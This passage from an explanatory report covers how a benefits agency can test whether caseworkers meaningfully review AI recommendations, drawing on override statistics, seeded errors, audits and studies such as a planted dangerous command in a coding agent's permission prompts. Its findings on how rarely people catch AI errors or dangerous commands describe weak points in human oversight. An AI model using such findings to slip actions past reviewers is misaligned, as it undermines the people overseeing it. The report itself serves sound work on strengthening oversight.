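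In April 2026, the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which doesn't mention overrides. Regulators still expect banks to monitor their models and compare outputs with real outcomes, but the guidance sets no enforceable standards. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. Supervisors would not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance if it stopped analysing overrides, but they could still act if poor model management led to unsafe practices.

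### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

To learn whether reviewers override the right recommendations, researchers need cases in which they know the machine was wrong. A fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave them thousands of real decisions to examine. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to "screen in", or send for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another predicts whether someone will call about the child again. Staff see the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's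 approval not to investigate.

The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen the wrong score for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with those the tool should have displayed. If staff had followed the tool blindly, they would have screened in the same share of calls at a given displayed score, whether or not that score was correct.

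The researchers used 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation, because staff had no recommendation to weigh or no choice to make.

Staff responded to the tool by changing which calls they screened in. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, but among calls whose correct score was in the mandatory screen-in range, it rose from 58% to 71%.

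They also overrode it selectively. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low because of the fault, but only about 30% of the others. When the correct score called for a mandatory screen-in, they were about equally likely to investigate the call regardless of the score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

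Staff responded less consistently to scores that were too high. They overrode the tool's mandatory screen-in label on 34% of all calls that received it and on 43% of those that received it by mistake, although each override needed a supervisor's approval. The difference between mistaken and correct labels is larger than these figures suggest, because the 34% includes the mistaken ones. Below the top range of scores, staff showed no such clear tendency to discount an inflated score.

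The investigations suggest that staff had good reasons for distrusting low scores. Among screened-in calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This check covers only screened-in calls, so it can't show how many at-risk children staff left out.

Nobody assigned the faulty scores at random, and many were only slightly wrong. The "correct" score is itself a prediction, which can be wrong about a family even when the software works. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think the working conditions helped. Staff could hear the caller and look up the original records, which still showed the history the tool had lost, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so we can't determine from the study which mattered or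 whether staff hired later would do as well.

The benefits agency should not assume that its caseworkers would match this result. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, earlier research found that people ignored algorithms mostly in forecasting tasks and deferred to them mostly in diagnostic tasks with a knowable answer. Predicting harm to a child is a forecasting task, but deciding a benefit claim is closer to diagnosis because the right answer is usually in the file. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which doctors read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that this evidence comes from single or limited studies.

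Hotline staff compensated for many of the wrong scores, apparently without realising the tool was faulty. If they had recorded reasons such as "score ignores earlier calls about this family", the county might have found the fault sooner. Bank supervisors had this use of overrides in mind.

### Splitting the rate

The agency can't wait for a convenient software fault, but it can compare override rates between groups of claims in which the AI makes more or fewer mistakes. Many models produce a confidence score, which estimates how likely an output is to be right. Suppose the AI has low confidence in 1,000 claims, and these contain half of its 400 errors. If the catch rate and false override rate are the same in both groups, the two reviews no longer look alike:

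| | Overrides among 1,000 low-confidence claims | Overrides among 9,000 high-confidence claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working review | 148 (14.8%) | 228 (2.5%) | 376 |
| Failed review | 48 (4.8%) | 328 (3.6%) | 376 |

Caseworkers who review the files concentrate their overrides where the errors are. But if the screen displays the confidence score, caseworkers can produce the same pattern without opening a file, by randomly reversing about one in seven low-confidence recommendations and one in forty of the rest. They would catch only about 35 errors. The agency should hide the score from caseworkers if it wants to use this pattern to test whether they are reviewing the files.

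The catch rate may also differ between the groups. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, and participants who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Low-confidence claims could therefore have a high override rate simply because they contain many errors, even while caseworkers miss most of those errors.

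Splitting the override rate by type of case can show where people pay attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, a program that writes and runs software, reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. A combined rate would hide this difference. The 3% rate isn't necessarily too low, because most of the actions may be harmless. Similarly, the agency would need to know how often the AI is wrong about self-employed claimants before it could say whether caseworkers override too few of those recommendations.

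Splitting the override rate by reviewer shows extremes that cancel out in the average. Suppose each caseworker reviews 500 claims a month. The average is about 19 overrides, but one caseworker might make none and another 38. A caseworker who overrides at the average rate would usually make between 10 and 27 by chance, and the probability of making none is less than one in a hundred million. The caseworker with 38 could be the best in the office or the one who overrides the most good recommendations, so officers need to check those overrides.

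Comparisons of override rates between caseworkers are fair only if the agency assigns claims at random. Otherwise, a caseworker who handles simple renewals may rarely see an AI error, while a specialist in disputed incomes sees several a day.

### Asking for the caseworker's view first

A low override rate can mean that caseworkers agree with the AI's recommendations or that they defer to them. To find out which, the agency can have caseworkers record their own decision before they see the recommendation. Ghanem recommends measuring how often caseworkers do this and how often their initial decision differs from the AI's recommendation.

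Suppose caseworkers working alone would decide 5% of claims wrongly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would initially disagree with the AI on 860 claims a month, and would be right on 380 of these and wrong on 480. In the working review, caseworkers keep their own view on 280 of the 380 and 96 of the 480, which produces the usual 376 overrides. If they always deferred to the AI, the agency would see 860 disagreements and no overrides, and could tell that deference had left 380 errors uncorrected.

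On another 20 claims, the caseworker and the AI are both wrong, so they agree and the comparison doesn't reveal a problem. This number would be higher if they tended to make the same mistakes, for example because caseworkers form their first view from the AI's summary instead of the file.

A person's choices can depend heavily on which option an AI happens to favour. In a randomised trial described in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a data set and an AI coding agent and asked for a policy recommendation. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible methods. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which method the agent would favour for each choice. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

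An observer who didn't know about the coin flips could have taken this agreement as evidence that the agent chose well. Because both options were defensible, the trial measured deference to the agent rather than failure to catch its errors. Caseworkers may defer less when a payslip plainly contradicts the AI.

When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts in the trial to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. So a well-written reason doesn't show that the caseworker reached the decision independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well as for disagreement. That would at least remove the extra work that discouraged people from correcting an AI in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

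Recording a first view takes time, because the caseworker has to decide the claim from scratch. The agency could do it for a random 500 claims a month and should expect about 43 disagreements. Hurried caseworkers may enter "pay" every time just to reveal the AI's answer, so officers should check some of the first views too. Recording first views also gives caseworkers practice in deciding claims without help.

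### Review time

The agency can sometimes show from workload alone that careful review is impossible. If a proper review takes 25 minutes, a caseworker with 500 claims a month needs 208 hours, which is more than a full-time job. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for each decision, and monitoring queue length. He thinks an organisation should not rely on people to approve each action if they don't have time to review it competently.

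The median review time can hide many rushed acceptances. If caseworkers accept 40% of claims after ten seconds and spend six minutes on each of the rest, the median is six minutes. The agency should therefore look at the whole distribution, which its indicator for acceptances in under a minute covers only in part. It should also look at how long caseworkers take over their overrides. An override after ten seconds is as suspicious as an acceptance after ten seconds, and many such overrides would suggest that caseworkers are acting on instinct.

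Both long and short review times can mislead. A file may stay open through lunch, and an experienced caseworker may need only 40 seconds for a simple renewal. If the agency redesigns the screen so that all the evidence fits on one page, review times will fall even though caseworkers are checking just as well. A timer can also miss work done elsewhere. At the Allegheny hotline, staff learned about a case from the phone call and the county's records, so the time they spent looking at the score would reveal little about how carefully they decided. A very short time is a good reason for an officer to re-check a decision, but it doesn't prove the decision was careless.

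### Coding agents and a rival reading of low override rates

People may also override less because they have found a better way to supervise. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code users, who could approve each action or let the agent proceed automatically and interrupt it when something looked wrong. As The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (rounds of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users.

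Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. If that is right, counting only rejected requests would make a change in how people supervise look like a decline in supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 even as the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

The figures fit other explanations too. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but users on automatic approval have to interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also set more ambitious tasks, which give the agent more chances to go wrong. The default setting at the time required approval for each action, so part of the shift to automatic approval may be users changing the setting to suit their preferences.

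An interruption rate has the same weakness as an override rate. A rise from 5% to 9% could mean that the agent makes more errors, that users notice a larger share of them, or that users interrupt good work more often. The study would need an independent record of when the agent was wrong to separate these.

The alternative interpretation is also less plausible for the benefits agency. A programmer can watch the agent work, run the finished code and often undo a mistake, but a caseworker who accepts a wrong refusal usually never sees the claim again. The claimant may miss a rent payment before anyone corrects the error.

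Still, experienced caseworkers might reasonably skim routine renewals and save their effort for difficult claims. If they do this well, most of their overrides should be on the claims where the AI makes most of its mistakes, and officers who re-decide a random sample of the skimmed renewals should find very few AI errors. If the officers find as many AI errors in that sample as in other claims, the caseworkers are skimming the wrong claims.

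## Planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them

The agency can use seeded cases, whose right answers it already knows, to distinguish a review that catches 70% of the AI's errors from one that catches 10%, even when both produce 376 overrides a month. If it places 50 seeded cases in a month's queue, caseworkers should catch about 35 when the review works and about 5 when it has failed.

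Both numbers vary by chance, but their ranges are far apart. Of the 50 seeded cases, a working review will catch between 29 and 41 in about 19 months out of 20, and a failed one will nearly always catch between 1 and 9. Even ten seeded cases would reveal a drop this large. A working review would catch three or fewer of the ten only about 1% of the time, and a failed one would catch more than three about as rarely. The agency uses 50 because it also wants to detect smaller drops.

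### From a past mistake to a seeded case

The agency needs errors that resemble the ones its AI makes. The best source is the officers' verdicts on random samples of claims, which uncover about 40 AI errors in every 1,000 claims, including those that caseworkers missed. The log of overrides would be a worse source because it contains only errors that somebody caught, which were probably easier to catch. When Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) planted 50 cancers in a hospital's routine breast screening for *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, they likewise included scans from women whose cancer a radiologist had missed a year or two before a later scan revealed it.

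The mix of seeded errors should also match the mix the AI makes. If a quarter of the AI's errors concern irregular income, so should a quarter of the seeded cases. Two officers then agree on the right decision for each case, because if they make a mistake, the agency will mark down caseworkers who decided correctly.

To disguise a case, the agency copies the old file, invents a new name, address and date of birth, and moves the dates forward so the claim looks current. Falsifying the AI's recommendation on a real claim would look more natural, but a real person could lose a month's rent if the software then failed to withdraw the case.

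Some of the invented claims should carry a correct recommendation. Otherwise, a caseworker who recognises an invented claimant also knows the AI is wrong. Evans and colleagues planted 50 normal scans along with the 50 cancers. Caseworkers wrongly change only one correct recommendation in a hundred, so the agency won't learn much about false overrides from these claims. It still needs the officers to check a sample of real overrides.

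The planted cases enter the ordinary queue unannounced at random times and go to whichever caseworker is next. Evans and colleagues spread theirs over nine months, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising one.

A planted error counts as caught if the caseworker changes the wrong recommendation to the right one. An officer should also read the caseworker's reason, because a caseworker who reverses a refusal over an unrelated point hasn't noticed the planted error, such as a misread payslip.

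The software withdraws a seeded case as soon as the caseworker decides it, before a letter or payment can go out. In the breast-screening study, the researchers kept the planted scans out of the official results, and radiologists learned that a scan was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report. The agency should check every day that the number of seeded cases withdrawn matches the number decided. It must also remove seeded cases from its monthly statistics and from any data it uses to retrain the AI.

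### A planted command in a coding task

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to carry out individual actions and reject 39% of its plans, but these rates don't measure whether users would notice a dangerous request. Anthropic published a test of this in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was false, so nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it.

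Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval about ±2 percentage points). The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw a single planted command, so these two rates compare different testers and don't track the same people as they tire. Still, the drop is what one would expect if repeated requests make approval reflexive.

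Real users might do better, because they have more to lose from a dangerous command in their own project than in a test environment. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the catch rate in ordinary use, but it is strong evidence that people can approve an obvious danger while appearing to review it.

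Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it used to promote an automatic check that replaces most of the prompts. That check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so using both would have stopped 943. However, the comparison covers only dangerous commands, and fully judging either the testers or the check would also require knowing how many harmless commands each stopped.

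### Doctors who didn't notice a failing AI

The agency might not need to plant errors if experienced caseworkers would notice the AI getting worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then reduced its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

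The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the share rose to 37.5%.

In the last block the AI was always wrong, so the participants' accuracy of 58% was also their catch rate. In the first block, however, the AI alone would have got 90% right, and the participants reduced this to 81%. They were therefore least useful when the AI worked well, and most didn't realise when it stopped working.

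Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. This produced no overall gain, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help. In the last block, this group got only 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their initial answers remained about as accurate as before, so they must have abandoned many correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

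The benefits agency can therefore measure deference well by recording a caseworker's first view, but doing so may not reduce it. The experiment was a short laboratory task with no patient to examine, and the accuracy of real systems rarely falls to 0% within 40 cases. The AI's accuracy also fell in the same order for everyone, so the researchers could not separate the effect of that decline from the effects of tiredness or practice. In the last block, they paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, which may have confused participants as well as warned them.

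### Why people miss rare errors

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when both are equally visible. Evans and colleagues measured this by planting scans showing cancer in routine screening, where about 1% of scans showed cancer even with the planted ones included. Radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 planted scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

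The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, so rarity was not the only difference. Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe a real patient's health is at stake.

Other experiments support the explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rarer, people wanted more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion c), but their sensitivity d′ did not change reliably. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices. The smaller studies tended to report the largest shifts, which suggests that the published average is too high. Inattention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to it.

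Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed used targets that appeared in 2 to 5% of trials, a range that includes the agency's 4%. Finding a contradiction in a claim file differs from finding a shape or a tumour in a picture, so the effect may be larger or smaller. Even so, an agency should not test its caseworkers in a training session where half the recommendations are wrong, because they will expect errors there and probably catch a larger share of them than they do at work.

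Because of this effect, a better AI can also lead to worse reviews. If a new model reduces the agency's AI errors from 400 a month to 100, caseworkers will see an error in one of every 100 claims instead of one in every 25, and they may miss a larger share of the errors. The agency should therefore measure the catch rate again whenever the AI improves or deteriorates.

Seeded cases make errors slightly more common, which can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Adding 50 errors to the agency's queue raises the share of wrong recommendations from 4% to about 4.5%, which probably matters little. A much larger increase did affect performance in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always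 contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials too.

A later experiment with two targets, T and O, revealed a drawback. When all the extra trials contained a T, students became better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in the extra trials. Letters on a screen are far simpler than benefit claims, and Becker and colleagues don't know how far the result extends to real work. If it does, an agency that plants only misread payslips could train its caseworkers to find misread payslips. They would catch more of the planted errors but still miss errors about self-employed income.

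### Evidence from airport screening

Airports have used planted errors on a much larger scale, through a method called threat image projection. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4% of them. A security officer who sees something suspicious presses a button, and a message appears at once if the threat was planted. The officer then inspects the bag again without the added image, because it might contain a real threat.

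*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examines whether the resulting scores reflect real ability. It analyses 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 officers over four years at a European airport, and compares the officers' scores with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. For each standard deviation increase in the projected-image score, the odds of passing a covert test rose by almost half.

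The scores also overstated how well officers detected threats. Officers found 79% of the smuggled threats and a larger share of the projected ones. According to Buser and colleagues, someone who detects 90% of projected images should not be expected to detect 90% of real threats. The agency should interpret results from seeded cases with the same caution. If caseworkers usually catch 80% of seeded errors and suddenly catch 50%, something has probably gone wrong, but the usual 80% doesn't prove that they catch 80% of the AI's real errors.

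Ghanem proposes a ratio that can help the agency see how far apart the two rates are:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{share of the AI's own errors that reviewers miss}}{\text{share of independently planted errors that they miss}}$$

If caseworkers miss 30% of the AI's errors but only 10% of the seeded ones, the ratio of the two miss rates is 3. Ghanem uses this ratio to detect reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, but it would also be high if the agency's officers had invented errors that were too easy to spot. In both cases, the catch rate for seeded errors overstates how many of the AI's errors caseworkers catch. The officers' random sample yields only about 40 AI errors a month, so the agency should combine several months of data before relying on the ratio.

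Planted cases can also look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 airport security officers to rate 600 projected images. After correcting for the number of missed images in their sample, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. The officers had an hour's training in what to look for, so they may have noticed more flaws than they would at work.

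Suppose caseworkers recognise a similar share of the agency's seeded cases, 17 out of 50, and always correct them. If their catch rate on everything else falls from 70% to 40%, they will still catch about 13 of the other 33 seeded cases, for a total of 30. The alarm is set at 27 or fewer catches, so it would sound in only about one month in six. If they recognised none of the seeded cases, it would sound almost every month.

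Repetition makes recognition easier. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years, while staff replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The officers may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images, and the researchers could not separate these effects. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

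The agency can tell whether caseworkers are spotting errors or just recognizing reused cases by comparing how many they catch in new and reused seeded cases. If they catch 85% of the reused cases but only 60% of the new ones, they have learned the reused cases. Ghanem advises keeping test sets secret and rotating them. The agency could also copy the covert tests by having outsiders submit invented claims through its public website. These would look like any other claim, but the AI would be wrong on only about one in 25, so the agency would need many of them or would have to choose types of claim that the AI often gets wrong.

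### How often to test

If a review fails the day after it passes a test, nobody will know until the next one. Engineers have the same problem with emergency valves and other equipment that can fail silently. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive a formula for the average share of time that such equipment spends in a failed state that nobody has discovered. Let λ be the failure rate and T the time between tests. The probability that the equipment has failed within a time t after a passed test is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the interval gives

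$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The approximation works because a failure is about equally likely to happen at any point between two tests, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval.

Suppose the agency's review fails once every 24 months, so λ is 1/24 per month. Suppose also that each failure matches the one described earlier, with a catch rate of 10% and 696 wrong decisions a month instead of 216. Each month of undetected failure then adds 480 wrong decisions.

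| Time between tests | Average detection delay | Share of time failed and undetected | Extra wrong decisions per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 12.5% | 1,440 |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 6.3% | 720 |
| 1 month | 0.5 months | 2.1% | 240 |

Reviewing 50 seeded cases a month takes caseworkers about 21 hours, at 25 minutes per claim. Testing monthly limits how many decisions the agency would have to reopen after a failed test.

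The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, the tests are evenly spaced, and λT is small. For six-monthly tests the exact answer is 11.5%, so the approximation is slightly too high. A constant rate is doubtful for human review, because a failure is more likely just after the agency changes the model or admits a new type of claim. The agency should run an extra test then instead of waiting for the end of the month.

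The formula also assumes that repairs are quick and restore the review completely. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that slow repairs increase the share of time spent in a failed state by the failure rate multiplied by the average repair time. If the agency needs a month to retrain its caseworkers, the review will spend another 4.2% of the time in a failed state, twice as much as it spends in undetected failure under monthly tests. The agency can avoid most of the harm by having a second officer check decisions during that month.

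A more serious problem is that the formula assumes every test detects a failure. Fifty seeded cases will almost always detect a fall in the catch rate to 10%, but they detect a fall to 60% in only 23% of months. The average delay in detecting the smaller fall is therefore about 3.9 months instead of half a month, which is longer than with a perfect test every six months.

Seeded cases may also cover only some kinds of failure. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes an emergency valve that engineers can test fully only when the plant shuts down, once every four years. With no other tests, the valve would be out of order 3.2% of the time. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects only some faults, reduces this to 1.5%. But even hourly partial tests would not bring the figure below 1.4%, because the remaining faults would go undetected until the next shutdown.

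The same could happen at the agency. Suppose half of the review's failures involve types of error that no seeded case contains, and officers discover those failures only in a thorough yearly check. Even with monthly seeded cases, the review would be failing undetected about 13.5% of the time, slightly more than if the agency tested for everything every six months. Adding the missing types of error would help far more than planting the existing ones every week.

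HSE restricts the formula to equipment that the plant needs no more than about once a year, because a test can then find a fault before an emergency exposes it. But the agency's AI makes about 13 errors a day, so a failed review lets extra errors through from the first day, and even monthly tests can only limit the damage.

### Telling staff about the tests

Planting false claims among real ones deceives caseworkers, who may feel that their employer is trying to trap them. The agency can reduce the deception by announcing the programme but not the individual cases. The radiologists in the breast-screening study gave written consent, and the hospital's ethics board approved the study. Airport security officers also know that projected images are used to monitor their performance. Caseworkers who know about the programme may check more carefully, but the agency can't assume that they will stay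 as careful if it stops planting cases.

Regulators can accept some deception of this kind. *Human review*, audit guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists "mystery shopping exercises" as one way to check that human review is meaningful. In the ICO's version, the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI, to test whether they stand by their judgement. A seeded case tests whether they notice the error.

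Seeded cases are also better kept out of appraisals because each caseworker sees too few of them for a fair judgement. Many airports use projected images to judge individual officers. European Union rules require extra training for officers who score below a minimum, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. But an airport can show each officer hundreds of images in six months. Buser and colleagues calculated how many it needs for a given reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison, required about 100 images per officer when scores were below 90%. The recommended minimum for decisions that affect someone's job is 0.8, which required 214 images on average.

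The agency has 20 caseworkers, so each receives two or three seeded cases a month. If the same numbers applied, the agency would need more than three years to compare caseworkers roughly and about seven to judge them fairly. By then, their skills would have changed. A caseworker who misses both of this month's cases may have been unlucky, since someone who catches 70% of seeded cases will miss two out of two about one time in eleven.

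Caseworkers can learn from the errors they miss. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback on missed targets, partly because people can't learn from a target they never saw. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find. A supervisor should therefore show caseworkers the seeded errors they missed, without congratulating them on each correct acceptance. The officers should then retire the case, because the caseworker knows the answer and colleagues may hear about it.

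## Auditing a random sample of decisions, and why appeals are no substitute

Seeded cases test caseworkers only on errors that someone at the agency has already thought of. A sampled error audit can also find errors no one anticipated, because the officers draw finished claims at random and any kind of mistake can turn up, roughly as often as it occurs in the agency's work. The audit also measures whether the final decision was right, which matters most to claimants, regardless of whether the AI or the caseworker caused the error.

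### Re-deciding finished claims

The officers first need a written definition of an error. Suppose an employer sends a corrected payslip a week after the agency refuses a claim. The refusal now looks wrong, but no caseworker could have known that at the time. An audit of the review should count only errors that a careful person could have found in the evidence the agency held on the day of the decision. An audit of how many people go without money they are owed should count this refusal too. The definition must also settle whether an award that is £2 too low counts as an error, and whether a correct refusal does if the letter cites the wrong rule. If the officers change the definition between two audits, the error rate can change even if the quality of the decisions hasn't.

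The sample has to come from all the decisions finished that month, including renewals that took ten seconds and claims the agency closed because the claimant never replied. A program picks 300 of the 10,000 at random, and the officers keep the list so that nobody can swap a difficult file for an easy one. They shouldn't replace missing files either, because a file may be missing for a reason connected with an error in it. If ten files are missing and the other 290 contain six errors, the error rate in the sample is between 2% and 5.3%.

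Two officers then decide each claim separately. The software hides the AI's recommendation, the caseworker's decision and anything that would reveal either, such as the letter to the claimant. If the officers disagree, a third officer decides without seeing either verdict. If each officer misjudges 2% of files and their mistakes are unrelated, the first two will disagree on about 12 of the 300 files, and fewer than one wrong verdict should remain after the third has settled those. Real officers will do worse, because people who trained in the same office tend to misread the same rules.

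At 25 minutes a file, reading 300 files twice takes 250 hours. Doing the same for 1,000 files takes more than 830 hours, which would occupy about five full-time officers for a month in an agency with 20 caseworkers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways for AI companies to track how well people oversee automated research, and rates retrospective checks of that oversight as the most laborious. It also notes that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

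### What 300 files can show

In a month when the review works, 216 of the agency's 10,000 final decisions are wrong, so a sample of 300 should contain six or seven errors. In a month when the review fails but reviewers make the same 376 overrides, 696 decisions are wrong, and the sample should contain about 21 errors. A fairly small audit can therefore distinguish the two months even though their override rates are the same.

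With so few errors, the simple formula for a confidence interval is unreliable. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, works better:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Six errors in 300 give an interval of 0.9% to 4.3%, and 21 errors give 4.6% to 10.5%. If the agency sets its alarm at 13 or more errors, the audit will detect the failed review about 98% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 1.5% of months when the review is working.

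A smaller failure is harder to detect. If caseworkers accept everything, all 400 of the AI's errors go uncorrected, and a sample of 300 should contain 12 of them. An audit of that size would raise the alarm only about four times in ten, which is why the agency audits 1,000 claims a month. With the threshold of 33 errors, the larger audit would detect the same failure almost nine times in ten, provided the officers judge the files correctly. Comparing one month's audit with the next needs further methods, since some differences between months are due to chance.

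Sometimes an audit finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a random sample of 300 cases contains no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 1% (3/300). Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* popularised the rule among doctors, because small trials often report that no patient suffered a particular side effect.

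A sample with no errors of any kind would be suspicious. Even when the review works, a sample of 300 claims will contain no errors only about one time in 700, so it is more likely that the officers have started approving files without reading them. The rule is more useful for rare and serious mistakes, such as payments to people who have died. If the officers find none in 300 files, there could still be 100 such payments a month. To show that there are fewer than ten, they would need to check about 3,000 files and find none.

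### Sampling some claims more heavily

The agency can get more from the same work by dividing the claims into groups, called strata, and sampling each separately. Its officers already judge 100 overrides a month. They can add 900 claims in which the caseworker accepted the recommendation and combine the two samples, instead of drawing another 1,000.

In a healthy month, they should find about 26 errors among the 100 overrides and 11 among the 900 acceptances. Simply adding these gives 37 errors in 1,000, or 3.7%, which is far too high because overrides make up 10% of the sample but only 3.76% of the claims. The officers have to weight each stratum by its real share of the work:

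$$0.0376 \times \frac{26}{100} + 0.9624 \times \frac{11}{900} \approx 2.15\%$$

The 95% margin of error is about 0.77 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for a simple random sample of 1,000. Without strata, the officers would have to re-decide nearly 1,400 claims to match that precision. The gain comes from sampling more heavily where errors are concentrated.

The same weights let an agency oversample a small group of claimants, or draw a separate sample of cases that nobody escalated. But strata don't always make the overall estimate more precise. If the officers took most of their sample from a tiny group, they would learn a lot about that group and less about everyone else.

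### Correcting for the officers' own mistakes

If the officers misjudge 1% of files, their count for 1,000 claims rises from about 22 errors to about 31. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. If q is the error rate the officers report, f the share of correct decisions they mark as wrong, and m the share of wrong decisions they mark as correct, then

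$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{q - f}{1 - f - m}$$

With q at 3.12% and both f and m at 1%, the formula gives 2.16%, which is the agency's real rate.

The correction works only if the agency knows f quite precisely. The same count would imply an error rate of 2.7% if f were 0.5%, but 1.2% if f were 2%. To measure f to within half a percentage point, the officers would have to decide about 1,500 claims whose right answers are already known for certain.

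Having a senior panel recheck only the 31 files that the officers marked as wrong takes less work. The panel will probably overturn about ten of those marks. It won't find wrong decisions that the officers marked as correct, but with m at 1% the sample usually contains none. The agency should mix in an equal number of files that the officers marked as correct and hide which is which, because panel members who know that every file counts against the agency may look for reasons to excuse it.

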